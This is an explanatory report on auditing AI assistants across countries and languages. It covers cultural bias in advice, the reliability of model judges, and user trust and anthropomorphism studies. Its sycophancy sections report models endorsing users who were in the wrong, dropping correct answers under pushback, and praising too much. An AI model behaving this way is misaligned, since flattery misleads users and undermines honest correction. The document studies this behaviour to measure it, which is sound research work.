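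Jeripity Venkata intended the dilemmas to be symmetrical, but most of the users in them already lean towards the individualist option. The student hates the course "deeply", and the wife does not want to give up her career. A model that helps people do what they say they want would score as individualist on both. To distinguish this from a preference for individualism, the audit needed mirrored versions, such as an eldest child who wants to stay with their parents while the family insists on the job abroad. In the dilemma about therapy, a doctor has recommended treatment after a year of severe anxiety, so advice to go may reflect medical guidance more than individualism.

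### How far to trust the judges

The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575. Averaging them gives an estimated reliability of about 0.73, which is good enough to compare averages over many answers but not to rank individual answers. These figures measure only how well the judges agreed with each other, and both could share a mistaken idea of what counts as individualist advice in Nigeria, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. The scoring instructions also included the user's country, which could have influenced the scores.

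Comparisons with human raters suggest that model judges are reliable for some tasks and communities but not others. In *The Culture Within* (2026), model judges agreed with people about 86% of the time on whether a reply followed a documented norm. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared model judges' scores for AI-generated stories with those of raters from five African communities. The correlations were above 0.8 with Luo raters, but about 0.3 with amaXhosa raters for most judges.

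A model judge can also score answers much too high. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a human annotator and a Gemini judge scored the same 1,238 answers. On two of the four criteria, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, and the judge's average scores were about ten times the annotator's. A study of Nigerian users that relied on such a judge could miss most of the failures.

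### The advice scores without the survey

The judges' scores can still show whether the advice changed between conditions. The American baseline averaged 4.23 across the three models.

| Country | Local language only | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
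| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.27 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 |

The models adapted their advice for some countries. Adding "I am from India" to an English request lowered the score by more than a point, to almost exactly balanced, and writing in Hindi had nearly the same effect. For China, Japan and Mexico, naming the country changed the score much more than writing in the local language did. Advice to Brazilian users stayed close to the baseline. These shifts don't fit the abstract's description of consistently Western advice, although the scores for most countries stayed on the individualist side.

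The audit treated English as Nigeria's local language, so the requests in Nigeria's first condition are word for word the same as the American baseline. This accidentally provided a check on the judges. They gave these answers 4.17 when told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when told the user was American, so knowing the country made little difference in this case. The identical wording also means that a third of the answers behind Nigeria's +1.85 gap came from requests that didn't suggest the user was Nigerian. With only the answers that followed "I am from Nigeria", the gap would be about +1.72.

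Japan's negative gap looks less striking in this table. Users who named Japan in English got advice that scored 3.50, the same as for China and Mexico, and still on the individualist side of balanced. Jeripity Venkata calls the result an outdated stereotype of a group-oriented Japan. That may be right, but the evidence for it rests on Japan's very high anchors, and two of them come from a question about respect for authority that the audit labels as a question about divorce.

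The evidence that the models advised deference at work also weakens. Adding the average anchor back to the gap gives a score of about 3.1 for the advice on challenging a manager, compared with about 4.3 for the wife's career and 4.2 for the arranged marriage. The models' advice was less individualist about work than about marriage, but it was balanced rather than deferential. The user had also said that objecting openly could seriously damage their career, so caution may have been sensible in any country.

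The effect of language differed by model. When the country was already named, switching from English to the local language lowered Claude's scores by 0.14 and raised Gemini's by 0.14. GPT-5.4's rose by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. That change was not much smaller than Gemini's, although Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country. All three changes are small on a five-point scale, and neither significant result would survive a standard correction for testing three models. The audit didn't include the statement "I am from the United States", so it can't separate the effect of naming a particular country from that of naming any country.

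Calling the models individualist may be too simple. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose between pieces of advice written to suit different cultural regions. The median model chose the Nordic-style advice about twice as often as expected by chance, and the models often justified their choices by appealing to group solidarity. A single scale from collectivist to individualist would not capture a preference for egalitarian, consensus-seeking solutions.

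Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on models from late 2026, so its numbers describe three models that their companies have since replaced.

### Country label, persona or prompt language

A researcher who wants to know what advice a Korean user gets could write to the model in Korean, state that the user is Korean, or tell the model to answer as a Korean. The last is easy to do because everything stays in English. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this method gives the same results as using the language itself.

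They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum and machine-translated them into 12 other languages. Eight models then answered the questions under several conditions, one of which kept the original English but added the instruction "You are a native Korean speaker". In one test, the models had to choose between *confrontation* (raising the problem directly with the other person or someone in authority), *redirection* (taking a less direct route, such as a mediator or a compromise) and *disengagement* (stepping back). The table shows averages across the models and the 12 languages.

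| What the model received | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English question | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Question translated and then put back into English | 35.4% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| English question with a native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Translated question, with an instruction to answer in English | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| Translated question, with an instruction to answer in that language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

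Confrontation was more common with the persona (32.3%) than with the change of language (28.8%), and its rate was closer to the English baseline. Translating questions into another language and back into English did not reduce confrontation, so meaning lost in translation probably doesn't explain the drop. Most of the drop appeared when the question was in another language, even if the model had to answer in English.

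The difference between persona and language varied widely by model. It was 11.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.4 for GPT-5.5, but no more than 2.9 for any of the five open models. Two of the open models were slightly more confrontational in the other language. A team that tested only an open model might have concluded that the persona was a good substitute for the language.

The written advice differed too. Answers with a persona contained more positive and supportive words, but a model judge rated them less concrete, less attentive to the relationship and less helpful for planning what to do. A second judge's ratings were mostly similar, and the main pattern remained when Won and Hu kept only the best translations. Their results show that the two methods are not interchangeable. But because they had no raters from the 12 language communities, they could not show which method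 is closer to the advice a Korean would give.

The language in which a model explains its answer can also affect the answer. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese and separately varied the language of the explanation. The language of the explanation accounted for about twice as much of the variation in judgments as the language of the dilemma. In Won and Hu's test, the language of the question mattered more, perhaps because the models only had to give a one-word choice.

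The right method depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Writing prompts in the local language is closest to what most users do, but language alone can't distinguish users in Algeria from those in Saudi Arabia, or English speakers in Lagos from those in Ohio. Stating the country isolates its effect, though few people begin a request for advice by naming their country. Clues like those in Miao and colleagues' conversations are more realistic. Giving the model a persona changes the adviser rather than the user, so it is a poor way to study users unless a product uses one.

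### Carrying out a sound audit

An audit should have people from each country respond to the same situations as the model, on the same scale. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) did this for norms in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in 10 situations, and four models estimated each society's average ratings. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. Using the local language helped modestly. The study tested the models' knowledge of norms rather than their advice, but because people and models used the same scale, their answers could be compared directly.

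For advice, a company could proceed as follows.

1. Collect dilemmas that people in each country actually face, and write a mirrored version of each in which the user wants the opposite. Use many more than ten, because repeating the same few dilemmas reveals little about others.

2. Put each dilemma to the model in English and the local language, with no country, with natural clues and with the country stated. Include the home country in every condition, and have native speakers check the translations.

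3. Ask people in each country what they would advise. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked 200 people in five countries both what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. The two can differ, and whether an assistant should follow either is a separate question.

4. Have several people from each country rate the model's answers without knowing which model or condition produced them. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which had speakers of 14 languages choose between human and AI-written morals for stories, used fluency and attention checks that removed about 15% of responses. Report how well the raters agree, since in *Toward Cultural Alignment* agreement ranged from good among Hausa raters to poor among Xichangana raters.

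5. Use a model judge for the remaining answers only in countries where it agrees with the human raters, and don't tell it where the user is from.

6. Compare the change in the model's advice between two countries with the change in people's own advice, separately for each model and type of dilemma. Repeat the audit when the company replaces the model.

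## Testing how a model praises, disagrees and corrects

The audits of advice tested what a model recommends to undecided users. But many users have already acted or formed a belief, and want to know what the assistant thinks of it. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the situation warrants. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, because the user may be right.

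*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported the most prominent evidence on the effects of AI sycophancy. All the participants lived in the United States, so the study is good practice for asking what would transfer to other cultures.

### A result from American users

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was 0%. The models endorsed what the poster had done in 51% of these posts.

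The study's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, this is an average over the ordinary requests and the Reddit posts. The 49% is probably in percentage points, because a percentage increase can't be calculated from a rate of zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in ordinary requests.

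Three experiments with 2,405 people tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant for eight turns. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

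| Experiment | People | Effect of endorsement on feeling "in the right" | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly changed these two effects. Participants rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted their source more, and were more willing to return to it.

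Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably reflect dominant American norms and may not generalise to cultures with substantially different ones. For example, they note that people in different cultures want different degrees of humanlike behaviour from AI. Their experiments also had no neutral reply, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so the results measure the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval. If people in another country minded a chatbot's criticism more than Americans do, that difference would be larger there even if approval affected them no more than it affects Americans.

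*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A choice like this is easier to compare across countries than a rating, since it doesn't depend on how people use a seven-point scale.

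Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments by Cheng and colleagues in several countries. A repeat would need to be large. In the live chat, the 95% interval for the effect on repair ran from −0.75 to −0.22, which implies a standard error of about 0.135. With another 800 people in Japan, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.53 points between the two countries' effects (2.8 × √2 × 0.135). The whole American effect was only 0.49 points, so they could easily miss the difference even if there were no effect in Japan. For the feeling of being in the right, the same calculation gives a difference of 0.45 points, which is a little under half of the American effect on that feeling.

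### What would have to hold elsewhere

The American result has several parts, and each relies on something about the model and something about people.

| Part of the result | What must hold for the model | What must hold for people |
|---|---|---|
| Models endorse users more than people do | It endorses about as often in the local language | Local people judge the same conduct as harshly |
| Endorsement makes users surer that they are right | Its approval is still recognisable as approval in that language | Users take a chatbot's approval as a judgment and not as politeness |
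| Endorsement makes users less willing to repair | It leaves out the other person's side | Repair is up to the user, and not to relatives or a go-between |
| Users prefer and trust the endorsing assistant | The alternative is about as blunt | People want an adviser who takes their side |

In the first row, the human judgments used for comparison are as likely to change between cultures as the model's replies. If a man invites his parents to live with him without asking his wife, readers may condemn him in one country but not in another, so the same reply supporting him could be sycophantic in the first and ordinary advice in the second. An auditor therefore needs local people's judgments before counting a model's endorsements as excessive.

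The second row depends on fine points of wording. The models rarely told users outright that they were right. In an example from Stanford, a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model wrote that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Depending on the language, the same thought could easily come out as warmer praise or as a polite evasion.

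The experiments also suggest which users would respond most. Endorsement had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective and, in one experiment, made people with positive attitudes to AI even surer that they were right. The average effect could therefore be larger in a country where more people hold those views, even if people with the same views respond alike in both countries. For the third row, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, which they suggest as a reason for the drop in repair. If a model's replies in Hindi mentioned the family more often, its approval might do less damage, although nobody appears to have tested this.

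### Whether models agree more in some languages

The largest comparison across languages points to training data more than to culture. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts in 38 languages, each paired with a reply that validated the user and one that refused or disagreed. They counted a model as sycophantic when it assigned the validating reply a higher average probability per token (a word or piece of a word). The table shows four of the models.

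| Model | 19 well-covered languages | 14 less-covered languages | 5 languages almost absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The less-covered group includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Mistral was nearly twice as sycophantic in that group as in the well-covered one, but Sarvam-M, a model designed for Indian languages, was no more sycophantic there. If Indian manners explained Mistral's result, Sarvam-M should have shown the same rise.

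However, a model that can't tell the two replies apart would pick the validating one about half the time. Most of the high rates are close to 50%, so they may reflect random choice rather than a preference for validation. That can't be the whole explanation, because several models picked the validating reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, tried to distinguish not knowing an answer from giving in when challenged. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged each answer, for example by saying that most people disagreed. The table shows how often a model abandoned a correct answer on questions about common misconceptions.

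| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |

Qwen gave in most often in English, which was also its most accurate language, and least often in Japanese. The same was true on a second set of questions. GPT-5.4 mini varied little between languages on the first set, but on the second it gave in most often in Japanese (30%) and least often in Spanish (14%). A stereotype of deferential Japanese conversation would predict the reverse of Qwen's result, and no ranking of languages fits all three models. Pokharel and Agrawal also count it as a failure when a model changes a *wrong* answer under pressure, which seems harsh because the user who says "That is incorrect" is right in that case.

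A model that agrees with more opinions in one language than in another isn't necessarily more sycophantic in that language. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, told three older models that a friend held some opinion about climate change, abortion, feminism or atheism, and asked each model for its stance. GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 of 353 opinions in Arabic and 63 in English. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 73 in Arabic and 11 in English. But a model might agree more in Arabic because it expresses different views on religion in that language, which would be a cultural shift in opinion. To show that the model was flattering the user, a study would need to give it each opinion and its opposite, and count how often it agreed with both.

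### A test of translation against cultural adaptation

Most of these studies translated English prompts, so they changed the language but kept the American situations and phrasing. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) tried to separate the effects of language and culture. Beacon is an English benchmark in which a model chooses between a principled reply and one that merely agrees. Sattigeri prepared 50 prompts in English, in literal Hindi, and in Hindi adapted to Indian culture. Four open models were 12 to 16 percentage points more sycophantic in the adapted Hindi than in English.

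Only one model, Qwen 2.5-Coder-7B, also answered the literal translations. It chose the sycophantic reply for none of the 50 English prompts, 1 of the literal translations and 8 of the adapted ones. Sattigeri concludes that cultural adaptation accounts for most of the gap, with an estimated effect of 14 percentage points and a 95% interval from 4 to 26. The interval is wide because the estimate is based on a difference of seven prompts.

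The published examples also contain little cultural adaptation. Several only replace an informal "I think" with a more formal "I believe", which may sound more certain as well as more deferential. In one, the literal and adapted versions of the user's claim and question are identical. The result suggests only that one small model may agree more with users who state their beliefs formally. Testing the same change of wording in English would show whether the effect depends on Hindi.

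The data also have problems. Sattigeri presents human agreement of 78% to 84% as a check on the prompts, but for every model this figure is exactly 100% minus the model's sycophancy rate, so it seems to restate the model's own score rather than measure human agreement. The evidence is too weak for a company to expect more flattery in Hindi because of Indian culture. Results for Hindi also conflict. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models corrected false health questions more often in Hindi than in English.

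### Direct and indirect correction

A model can disagree with a user so gently that the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested for this in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, using realistic requests that contained false statements from a set of exam questions. For example, a student revising for an exam repeats a false statement that a teacher supposedly made, and asks for search terms on the topic. Seven models answered the requests, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

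The researchers labelled individual phrases in the replies. *Explicit refutation* tells the user that the statement is wrong. *Indirect pushback* softens the point, as in "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", or the Hindi for "I would like to correct one small thing". Across all languages, 65.3% of the replies to such requests contained some pushback, and 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation. Nearly half of the corrections therefore also gave the user some encouragement to keep believing the error.

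The paper gives the rates for each language only in charts. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most replies that pushed back did so only indirectly. Four of the seven models gave explicit refutations less often in these languages than in English.

The paper notes that this fits the idea that speakers of Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba mostly live in high-context cultures, where people leave more unsaid. The evidence for classifying countries this way is weak. Models are trained on less Hindi and Yoruba text, so they may instead hedge because they are less certain of the answer. That explanation works less well for Chinese, which is among the languages with the most training text. To show that the models had picked up local manners, the researchers would also have needed corrections by people, such as a teacher in Ibadan answering the same student in Yoruba.

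### Whether readers notice the correction

An indirect correction may be tactful, as a good teacher's would be, but it may also leave the student believing something false. To find out whether it does, the same researchers tested 300 people on Prolific, 100 each whose first language was English, German or Chinese. Each person read five replies of one kind and rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading.

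Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the statements. After indirect pushback, they rated the statement inaccurate less than 29% of the time. Explicit refutation raised this to only 47% for English speakers and 44% for German speakers. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and the pushback took up only two or three, so readers may have missed it.

Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly significantly lowered belief. Chinese speakers may be better at picking up a soft correction, but the study can't establish this. Only about 25 people per language read each kind of reply. With groups that small, the gap between direct and indirect correction would have to differ between two languages by about 1.1 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the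 difference. The statements and replies also differed between languages, and the Chinese speakers were better educated and could live anywhere. The study left out Hindi and Yoruba, the languages for which the question is most pressing, because models don't consistently write natural-sounding replies in them.

A company could run a cleaner test by having native speakers edit each reply into two versions that differ only in directness, then asking readers to rate the statement's accuracy and the reply's politeness. Some of the statements should be true. The participants on Prolific saw only false ones, so anyone who became suspicious of everything would have seemed to understand the corrections.

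Suppose 70% of Hindi readers recognise that a statement is false after a direct correction. If 68% recognise it after an indirect correction and find that version more polite, the indirect version suits local manners. If only 35% recognise it, the indirect version fails as a correction, however polite readers find it. If the result falls in between, the choice should depend on the stakes. When the correction concerns the dose of a medicine, for example, clarity matters more because a misunderstanding is worse than brief embarrassment.

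### How much praise is too much

Studies cited in *Pushback in a Haystack* give some reason to expect praise to differ between countries. They report that compliments are commonplace in American English, and that praise is more conditional and restrained in South and East Asian cultures. Yet five of the seven models praised users most in Hindi. If the models were indirect because they had learned Indian manners, they had apparently not learned the norms for compliments. The cited research also covers situations unlike a conversation with a chatbot, such as South Asian parents praising their children.

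Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, offer a way to make the local standard explicit. They score how much praise a reply contains, *P*, and subtract the amount that the situation warrants, *W*. Anything left over is excess. For each type of praise, the warranted amount is

*W* = α ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁(*V* − *E*))),

where *V* is the quality of what the user wrote and *E* is the quality one would expect from that user, both from 0 to 1. A child who solves an easy sum has exceeded expectations more than an engineer who solves it, so the child's success warrants more praise. The constants α, β₀ and β₁ represent the norm, and researchers estimate them from people's judgments of which replies go too far.

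In an invented example, a reply with a praise score of 0.6 goes to a user who did exactly as well as expected, and β₀ is 0. The warranted amount of praise is then half of α. Where people praise generously and α is 1.2, the warranted amount is 0.6 and the reply has no excess praise. Where α is 0.4, the warranted amount is 0.2, so two thirds of the reply's praise is excess.

Using their own constants, Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4's rate was 53.9%. The constants come from the judgments of two of the researchers, which two American schoolteachers then checked. The teachers' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two experienced teachers in one country disagreed that much, so two raters from Osaka could not establish a Japanese norm.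 A team there would need many local raters to re-estimate the constants.

### Countries and individuals in ratings of helpfulness

Companies train assistants partly on people's choices between replies, so it matters whether people generally choose the flattering one. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three collections of such choices. For each collection, they took how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative and subtracted how often it was less agreeable.

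| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset in the five countries of their survey. Its contrast with Chatbot Arena was sharpest for moral claims that deserved correction, where the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A more international group may care less for flattery, but the datasets also differ in the replies on offer and the instructions to raters. Comparing the five countries within Community Alignment would be a much better test of culture, because the choices were collected the same way in each country.

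Zhang and colleagues describe PRISM as the most diverse open dataset before their own, with demographically balanced raters and conversations about values. Its replies came from 21 models, but they expressed such similar values that standard training methods could not learn people's differing preferences from them. Raters in two countries could therefore appear to have similar preferences in PRISM because they were not offered replies on which they would have disagreed.

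Measuring how much country matters requires splitting the variation in ratings into differences between countries and differences between people in the same country. Suppose average ratings of a reply's helpfulness have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across countries, and individual ratings within each country have a standard deviation of 0.9. Differences between countries then account for 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.9²), or 10%, of the variance. Adapting the assistant to each country would address that 10%, and letting users set their own preferences could address much more.

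Zhang and colleagues found a mix of values within every country, which suggests that individual differences are large. But the mix doesn't show how much of the variation those differences explain, and some of the apparent variety is due to chance. Each participant in their survey saw 20 of 60 requests, and about 70% of the requests concerned the two main value dimensions, so each participant made roughly seven choices per dimension. If someone chose at random among a traditional reply (0), a balanced one (0.5) and a secular one (1), the average of seven choices would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. People with no stable preference would therefore be scattered across every combination of values.

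If people who favour traditional replies in one half of their choices also favour them in the other half, their preference is stable and not due to chance. Community Alignment includes 2,582 sets of replies that at least ten people judged, so researchers can also measure how much people disagree about identical text. Researchers won't know how much of the disagreement about helpfulness comes from differences between countries until someone reports these results by country.

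## Comparing users' trust, engagement and results across countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust a chatbot more, and engage with it more, when it is designed to seem human. Critics of humanlike AI often assume they do, mostly on the basis of theory and Western data. Schimmelpfennig, who also led the re-analysis of *Many Labs 2*, ran two experiments with researchers at Google to see how 3,500 people in ten countries respond to the same AI model.

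In the first study, 200 Americans and 100 people from each of nine other countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They then rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Different habits in using rating scales could explain part of this difference. Japan and South Korea were in the lower group, so the difference doesn't divide East from West. Ratings tended to rise with a country's cultural distance from the United States (r = 0.52), but with only ten countries the correlation was not statistically significant.

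The rating questions may also have suggested some of the answers. When asked directly, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32.1%), whether it understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). The team used these remarks to design the second study.

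### Making a chatbot seem more human

The second study had 2,400 participants, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions of GPT-4o, which differed in humanlike design and sociability. The versions with humanlike design had a local first name and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of their replies. The versions with high sociability were warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. One version had both features, two had only one, and the fourth was a plain, factual chatbot with neither.

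Across all six countries, the chatbot with both the design and sociability features scored 0.386 points higher for human-likeness than the plain one, with a 95% interval from 0.251 to 0.522. Design alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. Neither feature made the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent or competent.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number of these to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the plain one, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Further tests ruled out an average effect as large as 0.2, which is good evidence that the humanlike features had little effect on average. But the researchers had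 told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. A friendly manner might do more for trust when people have no reason to think the chatbot is acting in its own interest.

People did engage more with the most humanlike version, sending 0.25 standard deviations more messages. The chatbot also wrote more in that condition without being instructed to, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that users and the chatbot may have prompted each other to continue.

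### Whether the effects differed between countries

The abstract reports that the humanlike features increased anthropomorphism (the attribution of human characteristics to AI) "across all sampled countries". But in the separate results for each country, the combined features significantly raised ratings of human-likeness only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and not in Egypt, India or Japan.

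This doesn't show that the effect differed between the two groups of countries. Each country had about 100 people per version, and judging from the width of the pooled interval, the standard error in one country would be about 0.17 points. If the true effect were 0.386 points everywhere, a sample of that size would detect it only about 63% of the time, and about four in ten such studies would find a significant effect in three or fewer of the six countries. The article reports no direct test of whether the countries' effects differed. Such a test would have missed all but very large differences, because two countries' effects would have to differ by about 0.56 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

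The results for Brazil and Japan look more convincing because they point in opposite directions. Humanlike features made Brazilians more inclined to use the chatbot again, to see it as a friend and to say they trusted it. Japanese participants whose chatbot had a humanlike design without the sociability scored lower than the plain group on all three. If two effects of the same change are each significant in opposite directions, and about equally precise, they also differ significantly from each other. However, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues link the Japanese results to one version of the chatbot and describe the Brazilian ones only as effects of human-likeness, so the two groups may not have been responding to the same change.

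Some of the differences between countries may also be due to chance. The team made 108 estimates, covering the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would be significant at the usual 5% level even if the features had no effect on anyone. Picking out the two countries that differ most exaggerates the contrast. The researchers label these analyses exploratory and warn against firm conclusions about any country, but elsewhere in the article they describe a "backlash" among Japanese participants and recommend that governance take account of culture.

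The chatbot may also have behaved differently. GPT-4o had to turn the same instructions into informal Japanese and Portuguese. In Japanese, an informal tone can mean dropping the polite verb forms that adults normally use with strangers. A Japanese user who disliked this might not object to a humanlike chatbot that spoke politely. The researchers and outside experts checked the versions for consistency across languages, but having ordinary native speakers rate the transcripts would better test whether the change was equally natural in each language.

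If the contrast is real, its cause is unknown. Individualism is an unlikely explanation, because Brazil and Japan are both on the collectivist side of Hofstede's older scores. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues speculate that Japanese users' familiarity with humanlike machines raises their expectations and makes them quicker to notice something false. Another possible explanation is cultural *tightness*, which means having strict social norms and little tolerance for breaking them. In *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services*, Sui, Shen and Zhou used more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments. They found that tightness reduced people's preference for humanlike AI services, apparently because it made them more anxious about social interaction. A follow-up in Japan and Brazil could measure this anxiety in each participant and test whether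 it explains the difference.

All of these results come from short, casual chats with one 2024 model, and companies have since released better ones. The results may not apply to someone asking about a tumour or a debt.

### Taking advice from an algorithm

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. The review *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots, algorithms* notes that people don't always trust algorithms, even when the algorithms make objective, calculated decisions, and that these reactions seem to depend on culture. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) describe handing a decision to an algorithm as giving up control in exchange for a better outcome. People in two countries could therefore differ because they value control differently or because they disagree about how good the algorithm is.

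Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023), in *From OECD to India*, compared 302 people in India with 351 in OECD countries, most of which are rich. About 73% of the OECD answers came from Europe. Participants played a drone operator in either a rescue mission or a defence against terrorists, and had 30 seconds to choose among three options. Some options would save more people on average, while others were more likely to save at least one person. Each participant got advice from a human expert in one set of decisions and from an AI in another. Afterwards they rated how capable each adviser was (*capacity trust*) and how sincere and ethical it was (*moral trust*).

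| Human adviser compared with AI adviser | India | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | +0.24 | −0.52 |
| Moral trust | +0.65 | +0.63 |
| Share of decisions that went against the advice | −1 point | 0 points |

Indian participants considered the human more capable than the AI, while OECD participants considered the AI more capable. Agrawal and colleagues tested this difference directly and found it clearly significant. Both samples placed more moral trust in humans than in the AI, by nearly the same amount. A company with only the Western data would have correctly expected Indians to find a human adviser more ethical, but would have misjudged which adviser they considered more capable.

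Neither sample followed one adviser more than the other, and people rejected roughly half the advice from each. Judging by the standard errors, the effect of adviser type probably differed between the samples by no more than about seven percentage points. So the difference in what people thought of the AI's ability did not noticeably affect whether they followed its advice, at least under time pressure in a game.

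The contrast in capacity trust also can't confidently be attributed to culture. The Indian participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the others from Prolific. The Indian participants were ten years older on average, 24% were women compared with 58% of the others, and 81% had studied mathematics compared with 36%. Agrawal and colleagues report that adjusting for such characteristics did not change the differences in trust. But their adjustment assumed that a characteristic like age shifts a person's trust in both advisers by the same amount, so it couldn't explain why one group preferred the human and the other the AI. To test whether these characteristics explain the contrast, they would have to let each one affect trust in the human and trust in the AI separately.

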